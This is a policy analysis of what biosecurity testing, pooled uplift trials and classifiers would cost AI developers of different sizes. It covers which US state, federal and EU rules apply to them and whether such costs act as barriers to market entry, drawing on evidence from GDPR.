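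The gap between large and small developers has widened since The Future Society made its estimate. In 2023 it counted no models above 10²⁶ FLOP. In February 2025, xAI's Grok-3 became the first model above that level in Epoch AI's data, and on current trends there would be about 30 by the start of 2027. A nonprofit or a start-up with $20 million can now train a 10²⁴ FLOP model. If biosecurity costs stay the same, they take up a shrinking share of spending at the frontier, but a growing share for anyone training a 10²⁴ FLOP model as computing gets cheaper.

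### Four developers and three packages

The table below applies the formula to the four illustrative developers. Basic testing is the $150,000 package priced earlier. The pooled option adds $190,000 to that, which is one model's share when 20 models split the cost of two trials a year. The full programme includes basic testing, a $1.9 million trial for that developer alone and the $1.1 million version of a two-stage classifier. Of these costs, only the cost of a trial is a published figure.

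| Illustrative developer | Assumed training budget (research, staff and computing) | Basic testing ($150,000) | Basic testing and pooled trial ($340,000) | Full programme ($3.15 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic group with a biological AI model | $1 million | 13% | 25% | 76% |
| Open-weight start-up | $10 million | 1.5% | 3.3% | 24% |
| Start-up near the frontier | $100 million | 0.15% | 0.34% | 3.1% |
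| Frontier developer | $1 billion | 0.015% | 0.034% | 0.31% |

Joining a pooled trial makes the biggest difference to the open-weight start-up. Running its own trial on top of basic testing, with no safeguards, would take 17% of its combined spending, compared with 3.3% if it joined a pool.

Every row of the table uses the same packages so that the shares are comparable, but the developers would buy different things. An open-weight start-up would pay for data filtering and a retraining test instead of a classifier. On the earlier estimates, those two together might cost from about $58,000 to $1.4 million. The start-up's share for a full programme would then be between 17% and 26%, so the 24% in the table is near the top of the range.

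An academic group would have even less use for the standard packages, which suit chatbots rather than protein-design models. It would be better served by a $12,000 expert risk assessment and, if the model needed restricted access, about $135,000 for the first year of hosting and user checks. Together these would cost about $147,000, or 13% of combined spending. The assessment alone would account for 1.2%.

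The table also leaves out the running costs of safeguards. For a start-up near the frontier with a $10 million serving bill, running the classifier and reviewing one in ten flagged requests would add about $142,000 a year. That would raise the cost of a full programme from 3.1% to 3.2% of the training budget.

Uncertainty about the cost of basic testing matters more. The low estimate was $19,000 and the high estimate was $576,000, so the open-weight start-up's share could be from 0.2% to 5.4%, and the academic group's from 1.9% to 37%. The frontier developer's share is less than 0.06% even at the high estimate.

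### Dearer experts and more frequent releases

If experts' rates doubled from $150 to $300 an hour, and management costs rose in proportion, basic testing would cost $267,000. The $300 rate is still lower than the $375 an hour The Future Society assumed for outside evaluators.

Frequent releases can matter more. Suppose the open-weight start-up spends the same $10 million over a year but releases four models instead of one. It would pay for basic testing four times. If it joined a pool that charges by the model, it would also pay for four shares of the trials. With a full programme, it would probably run one trial and build one classifier a year, since a laboratory trial takes far longer from planning to results than the three months between releases.

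| Package for the $10 million start-up | One release | Expert rates double | Four releases on the same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic testing | 1.5% | 2.6% | 5.7% |
| Basic testing and pooled trial | 3.3% | 4.4% | 12% |
| Full programme | 24% | 25% | 26% |

The figure for the full programme hardly changes because the trial and the classifier, which the start-up pays for only once, make up most of the cost. This calculation ignores the cost of adapting the classifier to each model. If the start-up repeated everything for each release, the programme would cost $12.6 million, more than its entire training budget. Repeating everything would take 11% of combined spending for the start-up with $100 million and 1.2% for the frontier developer.

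The start-up's costs also depend on how the pool charges its members. If 20 companies each paid a flat $190,000 a year, the start-up with four releases would spend 7.3% on basic testing and the pool, compared with 12% if it paid per model. A flat fee would favour companies that release often, which may include the largest ones.

A developer that releases four models does not necessarily need to do four times the testing. Arcee's two smaller Trinity models were steps towards the large one, and its chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, told Interconnects that the company made the smallest because it had some spare computing time. That model trained on 512 chips for a little over 30 days, which would cost about $740,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A separate $150,000 testing package would be 17% of the combined cost of training and testing it. A sensible developer would test the largest model thoroughly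 and run only cheap benchmarks on the smaller ones to confirm that they have less biology knowledge. If a regulator or customer insisted on the same tests for every model, the developer might not release a side project like this.

Frequent releases are less of a financial burden when each model has its own training budget. If the start-up spent $10 million on each of four models in a year, basic testing would still cost 1.5% of the training budget. The full programme would fall to about 8%, because the cost of one trial and one classifier would be spread over $40 million of training.

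### Where "negligible" fits

The Future Society called a share of 1.34% negligible. By that standard, every package in the main table is negligible for a frontier developer, and a full programme would be even at four times the cost. Hugging Face similarly says that general evaluations still look like a "rounding error" for models that cost $50 million to $100 million to train.

For a start-up near the frontier, basic testing and a share of a pooled trial are small costs beside the training budget, even with quarterly releases, but a full programme is a noticeable expense. Its $3.15 million cost would pay about 16 engineers for a year at $200,000 each. A company with a $100 million budget would notice their absence, though it could probably still build its model. A full programme would take about 1% of a $312 million budget.

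Basic testing is a borderline case for the open-weight start-up. One package costs as much as an engineer for nine months, which is tolerable if the start-up releases one model a year but harder to absorb if it releases four. The cost of a full programme is not negligible for this developer on any reasonable definition of its budget. Even Arcee, with twice as much to spend, would have put almost 14% of its combined spending into a full programme.

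Academic groups already know that evaluation can cost more than training. Hugging Face describes a benchmark for scientific models where training one model takes 12 hours on one chip and a full evaluation takes 80 such runs. A group's own researchers know how to do that work, and their grants may cover it, but a $150,000 biosecurity package would take money from salaries to pay for skills the group lacks. The cost becomes negligible only if the group can share it. If ten groups with similar protein-design models split one $12,000 risk assessment, each would pay $1,200, or about 0.1% of its combined spending.

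## Which developers do laws and bills oblige to pay?

The American states that regulate frontier AI don't oblige smaller developers to test their models for biological risk. California, New York and Illinois place their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act has no revenue floor, and its strictest rules apply to any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That much computing for a final training run costs about $28 million at recent prices.

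A law can make biosecurity spending a condition of market entry only for the developers it covers. Other developers can release their models without paying, though some may choose to pay.

### The rules in December 2026

| Law | Who has the main duties | Duty on biological risk | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks | January 2026 |
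| New York RAISE Act | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Nearly identical | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Developers above 10²⁵ FLOP, whatever their revenue | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | August 2025 |

The New York date comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois audit date comes from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

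Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* covers the two older state laws. Both count expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon as a catastrophic risk if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Both require large developers to explain how they assess and reduce such risks and how they use outside assessors. New York also requires them to register and pay a share of the regulator's costs, and it exempts academic research at accredited universities.

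A smaller developer that passes 10²⁶ FLOP has lighter duties. In California, it must report serious safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish a report with each model, with details such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. The report must also summarise any risk assessments made under the developer's safety plan, but only large developers need such a plan.

Even for large developers, the two laws don't prescribe particular tests, and Gluck notes that this leaves it unclear how much testing is enough. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends the approach because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But the approach also lets each company largely decide how much to spend on biosecurity. A company that promises only benchmarks, for example, doesn't break its plan by skipping a laboratory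 trial. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own plan, about a third of the $3.15 million estimated earlier for a full programme.

The EU's rules are broader. The European Commission lists making biological weapons easier to develop among the systemic risks that developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must assess, in particular by evaluating those models. The rules apply to developers anywhere in the world that supply a model commercially in the EU, even free of charge. Developers of open-weight models above this threshold are not exempt and may need to assess these risks before release.

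The AI Act calls for its Code of Practice, which explains how developers can comply, to offer small firms simpler ways to meet the duties that apply to all general-purpose models. For models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act's only concession is that reporting commitments should reflect a developer's size and capacity, while staying proportionate to the risk. A start-up with such a model might therefore write shorter reports, but it would still have to evaluate the model.

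California legislators also considered SB 813, a 2025 bill to let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and give participating developers some protection in lawsuits. It is unclear whether the bill became law. As introduced, it made certification voluntary, so it would have given smaller developers a reason to pay for verification without requiring them to. Virginia has so far ordered only a study of a similar system, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

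### Where the four developers fall

Laws count the computing that goes into the model, not the developer's whole budget. Olmo 3 32B took about 10²⁴ FLOP, and its final training run cost $2.75 million. At that price, 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $28 million and 10²⁶ FLOP about $275 million. The table assumes that each developer spends a quarter of its training budget on the final run, slightly more than the share estimated for MiniMax.

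| Illustrative developer | Assumed training budget (research, staff and computing) | Estimated final run | Above the EU line? | Main duties under US state laws? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic group with a biological AI model | $1 million | 9 × 10²² FLOP at most | No | No |
| Open-weight start-up | $10 million | 9 × 10²³ FLOP | No | No |
| Start-up near the frontier | $100 million | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No, but close | No |
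| Frontier developer | $1 billion | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP or more | Yes | Yes |

The calculation puts the frontier developer just below the American threshold, but real frontier developers are well above it. They can probably buy computing for less than Ai2's assumed price, and their budgets may exceed $1 billion.

The academic group is outside these laws for a second reason. Both California and the EU regulate models that can do a wide range of tasks, and a model that only designs proteins probably doesn't qualify, however much computing power was used to train it. These laws therefore do little about biological AI models, although some of those models could be relevant to making a weapon.

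The start-up near the frontier is the only smaller developer in the table with a real chance of being legally required to test. If it spent 30% of its budget on the final run instead of 25%, it would pass the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Basic testing would then cost it 0.15% of combined spending, and a full programme 3.1%, although the Act doesn't list that programme's items as requirements. The start-up could stay below the threshold by stopping training slightly earlier, but the European Commission can still designate a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users.

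Under the AI Act, a start-up that adapts someone else's large model may count as the provider of a new model, but the Commission says the systemic-risk duties should apply to such firms only in clearly specified cases.

### Pressure on developers outside the laws

A developer that no frontier law covers may still have reasons to test. A large customer can ask for test results before signing a contract, and an investor can do the same before investing. This pressure is likely to be stronger for start-ups that sell to laboratories or governments, because a bank buying a model to summarise documents probably won't care much about virology.

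Victims of an attack could also sue. Ordinary liability law applies to small companies as well as large ones, but it gives a start-up with few assets a weaker incentive to test, because the start-up can't lose more than it has. A $10 million company that contributed to a $1 billion disaster would pay at most 1% of the damage, unless it had insurance. An insurer might demand testing before covering the risk.

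Some companies make their own promises, such as Magic's on biological weapons tests. SB 53 lets California's attorney general sue a large developer for breaking its published plan, but it doesn't give the state that power over a smaller company's policy. President Trump's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, an industry-wide pledge, also relies largely on companies to police themselves, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

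### How many hours would RAISE take?

The best-known estimate of the work a state law would require comes from Rinehart (2025), a critic of the RAISE Act. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* estimates that compliance with the act would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, roughly half to one and a half times a full-time employee's working year, and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year.

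| | Hours | At $100 an hour | At $250 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,070–2,810 | $107,000–$281,000 | $268,000–$703,000 |
| Each later year | 280–1,600 | $28,000–$160,000 | $70,000–$400,000 |

The lower rate is the one assumed earlier for employed staff, and the higher rate might suit lawyers and consultants.

Rinehart got the hours by asking several language models to read the bill and estimate the work involved, not from companies' records. He had tried a similar method on three other AI bills and found that the models' figures were often close to official estimates but higher for ongoing costs. The official estimates are also forecasts, so this agreement doesn't show that either set is right. He acknowledged that the wide range for RAISE reflected deep uncertainty.

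The bill also changed after he wrote. The June 2025 version required regular third-party audits and five years of detailed testing records, and it covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. The text Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December is much closer to California's law. It has no annual audit requirement, but it adds registration and fees. The Future Society's estimate for the EU has the same weakness, because it was also based on a draft.

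The hours are only a rough guide to the size of the paperwork. They probably leave out the cost of an uplift study or a classifier, which RAISE doesn't specifically require. Even the top figure, $703,000, would be 0.14% of revenue for a company with just over $500 million in revenue. If the true cost were five times as high, it would still be less than 1%. These duties cost the three smaller developers in the table nothing.

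### Why a fixed FLOP line reaches smaller firms

A FLOP threshold stays the same while the price of computing falls, so a cheaper model crosses it each year. The time until a developer can afford to cross the line depends on three numbers:

Years = halving time × log₂(cost of the line today / what the developer can spend on its final run)

Suppose, for simplicity, that the price of computing halves every two years. The start-up near the frontier, with $25 million for its final run, could afford 10²⁵ FLOP after about three months and the American line of 10²⁶ FLOP after about seven years. The open-weight start-up, with $2.5 million, could afford 10²⁵ FLOP after about seven years. If prices halved every year, the waits would be half as long. Raising more money would also shorten them.

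Governments can change which developers these laws cover. The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation, and New York's regulator can write detailed rules, but California's technology department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, treats which companies to include as one of the main choices California still faces.

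Raising a threshold as frontier models use more compute would spare small firms, but it could miss a model able to help someone make a biological weapon. Developers learn over time to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a 10²⁵ FLOP model from 2026 may be more dangerous than one from 2023.

### The dispute over 10²⁵ FLOP

This problem became part of a political argument in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The next day David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, warned that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected to the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. In late November he added that the threshold was about a hundredth of what leading models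 use, and that smaller firms would find the costs harder to absorb, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

In June, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed covering developers that train models above 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue cutoff would rise with inflation. Anthropic had earlier proposed a revenue cutoff of around $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*, so the change favours smaller firms.

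The financial test largely answers Sacks's objection, if the bill includes it. An Anthropic spokesperson told reporters that the bill represented the framework's proposals, and Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, called it a translation of them into legislative language. If the bill does follow the framework, it would cover none of the three smaller developers, however cheap computing became. It would cover a start-up only once the company had grown very large or raised enough money to spend $1 billion a year. If the bill used only the FLOP threshold, Sacks would be right that it would soon cover ordinary start-ups.

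He could still object that the scope might widen later. Anthropic wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. Without a financial test, such a threshold could cover a small firm that trained its model efficiently. Exempting that firm would be hard to justify on safety grounds, because its model would have dangerous abilities.

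Safety advocates attacked the draft for being too weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, and that the bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Cimino's reply mainly addressed those complaints. He promised to revise the wording on state laws and said that the thresholds for catastrophic harm probably needed another look, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

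### Other federal bills

The federal alternative with the most detail on scope is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It used the same 10²⁶ FLOP threshold as the states. Unlike them, it also excluded developers with less than $50 million in revenue from even the lighter duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. An academic group or a new start-up would have had no duties under the draft, whatever model it trained. The two representatives introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

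By early December Congress had three main proposals before it: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would require a new Commerce Department regulator to set up evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

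The MONITOR Act would affect entry most directly, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, whereas SB 53 lets a company release a model and argue afterwards about whether it did enough. The developer would earn nothing from the model until the regulator approved it, so delay could cost more than the tests. The illustrative start-up spends $500,000 a month on staff and computing, so a three-month wait would cost it $1.5 million, ten times the price of basic testing.

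### What would a required audit cost?

No price for the audits in these laws and bills appears to be public. Illinois won't require any until 2028. The Great American AI Act would have required one every six months, but only from large developers. Unlike the biological assessments priced earlier, an audit requires the auditor to check whether the company follows its own safety plan, read confidential documents and cover other dangers, such as cyberattacks.

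As a rough upper estimate, an audit covering four kinds of risk would cost $1.4 million if each kind cost $348,000, the high figure for an outside biological assessment. Two audits a year would cost $2.8 million, or 0.6% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. If a future law extended the same duty to the start-up near the frontier, the audits would make up 2.7% of its combined spending on audits and training, nearly as much as a full biosecurity programme would.

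The rules for auditors could raise or lower the price of audits. The Great American AI Act would have required auditors to hold a federal licence, which would probably raise fees by limiting the number of firms allowed to do the work. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the companies they assess. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects auditors under such a system to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic warns of the same problem in its own framework and suggests having government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

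Demand for safety auditors may rise before there are enough qualified ones. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December. Large companies will compete with start-ups that want voluntary assessments for many of the same scarce specialists, and can pay more.

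## Can costs of this size keep a developer out of the market?

Basic testing costs $150,000, which is too little to keep many start-ups out of the market but could stop an academic group with no spare money. A full programme costs $3.15 million, which could deter a start-up with a $10 million budget if someone required the programme and no funder paid for it. For companies that can raise the money, waiting for an evaluator and not knowing how much testing is enough may be bigger obstacles than the price.

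### Two meanings of "entry barrier"

Economists have disagreed about what counts as a barrier to entry since the 1950s. In 1956 Joe Bain defined it as an advantage that lets established firms keep prices above the competitive level without attracting new firms. He thought that economies of scale and large capital requirements had this effect. In 1968 George Stigler proposed a narrower definition: a cost that firms must bear to enter an industry but that firms already in it do not. *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis* (McAfee and Mialon, 2004) describes the confusion that followed in American courts. In 1984 one court treated a large capital requirement as a barrier, while in 1986 another applied Stigler's definition and found no barriers in the insurance industry.

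Biosecurity testing can be a barrier to entry by Bain's definition, because most of the cost is fixed. Suppose a start-up expects $10 million in sales from a model and an incumbent expects $5 billion. A full programme would cost the start-up 32 cents per dollar of sales and the incumbent less than a tenth of a cent. The incumbent could therefore charge noticeably more than its costs before the start-up found it worthwhile to compete. Basic testing would cost the start-up only 1.5 cents per dollar, which would give the incumbent very little room to raise prices.

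On Stigler's definition, the same tests are probably not a barrier, because Anthropic and OpenAI also pay to test each new model. One-off costs are harder to classify. CentroCompetencia, a Chilean centre for competition law, notes a dispute over whether Stigler meant costs that incumbents don't pay now or costs they have never paid. Anthropic has already built its classifiers, so the $1.1 million a start-up would pay for one is a barrier if only current costs count, but not if past costs count too. Incumbents also benefit from having started earlier, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, before any of the biology benchmarks priced earlier existed, and could earn money for years before it had to pay for such tests.

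Carlton (2004) argues in *Why Barriers to Entry are Barriers to Understanding* that the label matters less than how quickly new firms enter. He imagines a government that issues only 100 licences to operate in an industry and lets firms trade them. Every firm pays the same price for a licence, so there is no barrier in Stigler's sense, yet the government has restricted entry. McAfee and Mialon account for timing by adding the "antitrust" barrier, a cost that delays entry and leaves society worse off than immediate entry at the same cost would. A slow assessment could be a barrier of this kind even if every developer paid the same price and waited equally long.

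### The argument that rules protect incumbents

David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, made the best-known version of this argument in October 2025. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state rules that he said were damaging start-ups, according to Pietsch (2025) in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei rejected the charge and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company, according to Nolan (2025) in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

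Several others took up the argument in September 2026. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, chief executive Aidan Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but accuses a few dominant companies of forming a cartel to write the rules for everyone else. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, warned of an "oligopoly" that would control AI policy, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* Gomez's company competes with the firms he criticises. Lonsdale has invested in Anthropic and might profit from the outcome he opposes, so his criticism is harder to dismiss as self-interest.

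Neither man was talking specifically about biological tests. The argument applies to those tests only if the rules cover small firms, the cost is fixed and high enough to deter entry, and incumbents gain when small firms stay out.

The rules mostly do not cover small firms today. The American state laws place their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and only the EU's rules could reach a start-up near the frontier. Critics can reply that the laws may widen, and that regulators have shut out newcomers before. In *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News, Erick Erickson writes that the Civil Aeronautics Board did not approve a single new major airline in 40 years. Gomez points to the three credit-rating agencies that the American financial regulator approved in 1975. The regulator never published criteria for approving others, and 25 years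 later there were still only three.

In both examples, firms stayed out of the market because a regulator withheld permission, not because testing was expensive. The examples are good arguments against a licensing system with unpublished criteria, but they are less relevant to California's SB 53, which lets developers release models without asking for permission. The rating agencies also resemble AI evaluators more than AI developers, since they assessed other companies' products and were paid by those companies.

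The cost of testing is largely fixed, though developers can share some tests. The cost of running a classifier varies.

**The cost is high enough to deter entry, mainly by developers who are not trying to reach the frontier, such as a small company that publishes open-weight models.** It is a less serious deterrent to a start-up near the frontier, because computing and staff cost far more than testing does. On the earlier assumptions, such a start-up spends $25 million on its final training run, about 167 times the cost of basic testing and eight times the cost of a full programme. To match the leading companies it would need perhaps $1 billion, and investors willing to provide that would be unlikely to refuse another $3 million for testing.

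A leading company gains from keeping a rival out only if that rival would have taken its customers or forced it to cut prices. A start-up with $10 million to spend probably can't do much of either. Cheap open-weight models are a bigger commercial threat. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that large American companies are warning of danger just as Chinese open-weight models erode their advantage. Incumbents would gain much more from a rule that made such models hard to publish than from one that added the cost of a biology test.

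But the incumbents don't agree about open-weight models. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the biggest AI companies, apart from Anthropic, signed a letter supporting these models in July 2026. The letter came from Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA.

The companies' influence over the tests may be a better reason to worry than their cost. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wanted something like the body that oversees American stockbrokers. If the founding members chose the tests, they could favour methods that suit their own models and staff. Two other objections to the companies' conduct would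 apply even if testing were free. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the large companies' request for an exemption from competition law a "ruse". Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, objects to Anthropic drafting the law that would govern it.

### Why the cost share can mislead

A small cost can still matter to a start-up because the start-up has to pay it before earning any revenue. If investors want a 30% yearly return, $150,000 spent on testing a year before the first sale has to bring in $195,000. A start-up that has spent nearly all its money on training may not be able to find even the $150,000.

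Extra costs also matter most to projects that are barely worth starting. Suppose the expected profits of viable $10 million projects are spread evenly between zero and $5 million. Basic testing would make 3% of them unprofitable. Adding a share of a pooled trial would raise that to 7%, and a full programme would raise it to 63%. The profit range is invented, but with any similar spread, a cheap package would make few projects unprofitable and an expensive one would make many unprofitable.

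If basic testing made a project unprofitable, falling computing prices would soon make it profitable again. If computing makes up half of a $10 million budget and its price halves every two years, the start-up saves $150,000 by waiting about a month. Saving $3.15 million would take nearly three years. The waits could be longer, because competitors' costs would also fall, which might force the start-up to lower its prices.

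Even if testing takes a large share of the budget, it may not stop a developer whose backers are willing to pay. Investors care about the return on their money, not about how much of the budget goes to testing, and some also have aims besides profit. Fortune (2026) reports that in April 2026 Schwarz Group, a major shareholder in the German start-up Aleph Alpha, committed $600 million in future financing as part of an alliance between Aleph Alpha and Cohere. The article presents the deal as part of a push for countries to have their own AI companies. The $600 million would pay for a full testing programme 190 times over, and a backer with such aims would be unlikely to withdraw over the cost of one.

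An academic group can't sell shares, so it depends on what its grant allows. Spending $150,000 on testing, the 13% share calculated earlier, does no harm to the project if the funder includes it in the original award, but it could stop the release if the group has to ask for the money after committing its grant to salaries and computing.

### Delay

If a start-up that spends $500,000 a month waited out the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, it would spend about $460,000 in that time, three times the price of basic testing. It could shorten the wait by having evaluators test an unfinished version of its model. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, also favours testing during training, though his reason is that a dangerous model could do harm before its release.

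Four weeks is also a long time in this market. David Robinson, a former leader of OpenAI's safety team, described the time between model generations as "measured in weeks", according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). A start-up whose model is slightly better than its rivals' may lose that lead within four weeks.

### Too few evaluators

In July 2026 some evaluators told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often shared one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits, so they couldn't run large tests in time. Accurate tests of security skills were also becoming too expensive to build because they used so much computing.

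Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said the deadlines are short and access is limited because companies let evaluators in voluntarily, so evaluators have to "stay on their good side". Sometimes the time is too short for any useful result. For example, according to miclchen's list, Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long.

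These complaints concern frontier companies, and many are about cybersecurity. They don't show that evaluators have turned start-ups away. A start-up might even be an attractive client if it offered more time and fuller access. But a team that spends 20 business days on each model can assess only about 12 a year. Four frontier models came out during the eight weeks of Active Site's trial. At that rate, 26 a year, frontier models would fully occupy two such teams. An evaluator with a free month would also have a good safety reason to assess the most capable model instead of a start-up's.

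A legal requirement to use an approved evaluator could make the shortage worse. The available places with evaluators would then work much like Carlton's 100 licences. Every developer might face the same price, but some would have to wait or give up.

### Dangerous information and legal risk

To test a model properly, a developer needs dangerous questions and reliable answers to them. The people who have this material have good reasons not to share it widely. A large developer can produce much of it in-house, but a start-up has to ask others for it.

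Money doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In cybersecurity, evaluators can buy dangerous information. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that details of one unpublished software flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Biology has no comparable open market, so a start-up has to persuade someone to trust it with the material.

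Testing also creates a written record. If a start-up learns that its model gives dangerous help and releases it anyway, lawyers for victims of misuse can use the test results in court. A company that never tested would have no such record, although a court might hold the lack of testing against it. Large companies have staff lawyers to weigh these risks, but a small one would have to pay for advice or guess.

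### How much testing is enough?

The state laws don't prescribe particular tests, and customers may each want something different. McAfee and Mialon explain that this kind of uncertainty can delay entry, because a firm that can't recover its money after entering may do better to wait if it expects to learn more about the market soon.

Suppose a start-up expects a project to earn a profit of $2 million before testing costs. Customers are equally likely to accept basic testing, which costs $150,000, or insist on a full programme, which costs $3.15 million. The average cost is $1.65 million, so starting now brings an expected profit of $350,000. If the start-up waits until the requirement is clear, it can go ahead only if customers accept basic testing. That gives it a 50% chance of earning $1.85 million, or an expected profit of $925,000. Waiting is better unless the delay costs more than $575,000.

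A clear rule would end the wait, but if it required the full programme, it would also end this project. Some executives seem to prefer even demanding rules to unpredictable ones. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June 2026, AI executives who had supported President Trump's deregulation called his case-by-case interventions worse than anything President Biden had proposed. By October, however, founders and investors whom the Associated Press met at events in San Francisco welcomed the government's hands-off approach and expected it to raise profits for companies that build AI defence and security systems. Neither report shows how many companies entered the market or stayed out.

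### Evidence from Europe's data protection law

There seems to be no study of whether biosecurity testing has kept any AI developer out of the market. The closest evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. It required app developers to get permission before using people's data for purposes such as targeted advertising, and to let users see, correct and erase their data, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*.

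*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studies 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concludes that GDPR drove out about a third of existing apps and cut the entry of new ones by about half. ITIF (2022), a technology policy think tank, gives the exact fall in entry as 47.2%. The paper also models how users choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them. It uses the model to compare the long-run market with and without GDPR, and finds that the law reduced consumers' benefit from apps by about a third.

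That is a very large effect, and the law may not have caused all of it. Google was also removing low-quality apps from its store in those years, and the two causes are hard to separate without more data from Google. The comparison of long-run markets also depends on the model's assumptions about what users would have done with apps that nobody launched.

Research on company finances found smaller effects. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) estimates that GDPR reduced the profits of companies operating in the EU by 8% on average and their sales by 2%. Among small technology companies, the fall in profits was almost twice the average. Profits fell much more than sales, which suggests that compliance costs hurt companies more than the loss of customers did.

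*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a global cloud-computing provider to compare EU firms with similar American ones before and after the law. It reports that the EU firms cut the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15% relative to the American firms, which is consistent with a 20% rise in the cost of data. But data was a small part of what most firms spent, so total production costs rose by only 0.1–0.5%.

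A cost increase that small can still substantially reduce a thin profit. If a firm spends $95 to earn $100, a 0.5% rise in its costs cuts its $5 profit by almost 10%. Demirer and colleagues' estimate also leaves out costs unrelated to data and computing, such as legal fees.

GDPR compliance costs also rose with firm size. ITPro's *GDPR costs are forcing firms to rethink data strategies* quotes survey figures for typical costs of $1.7 million at small and medium-sized firms and $70 million at large ones. The large firms paid about 41 times as much, but many were probably more than 41 times bigger, so the smaller firms could still have paid more relative to their size.

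GDPR is an imperfect guide to biosecurity rules because it covered nearly everyone who handled Europeans' personal data, including people who built apps alone, while the American frontier laws don't cover most small developers. Unlike a biology test, GDPR also limited a source of revenue, targeted advertising. And an app can cost so little to make that a modest legal bill may exceed everything its developer has spent, whereas a start-up training a language model has already committed millions.

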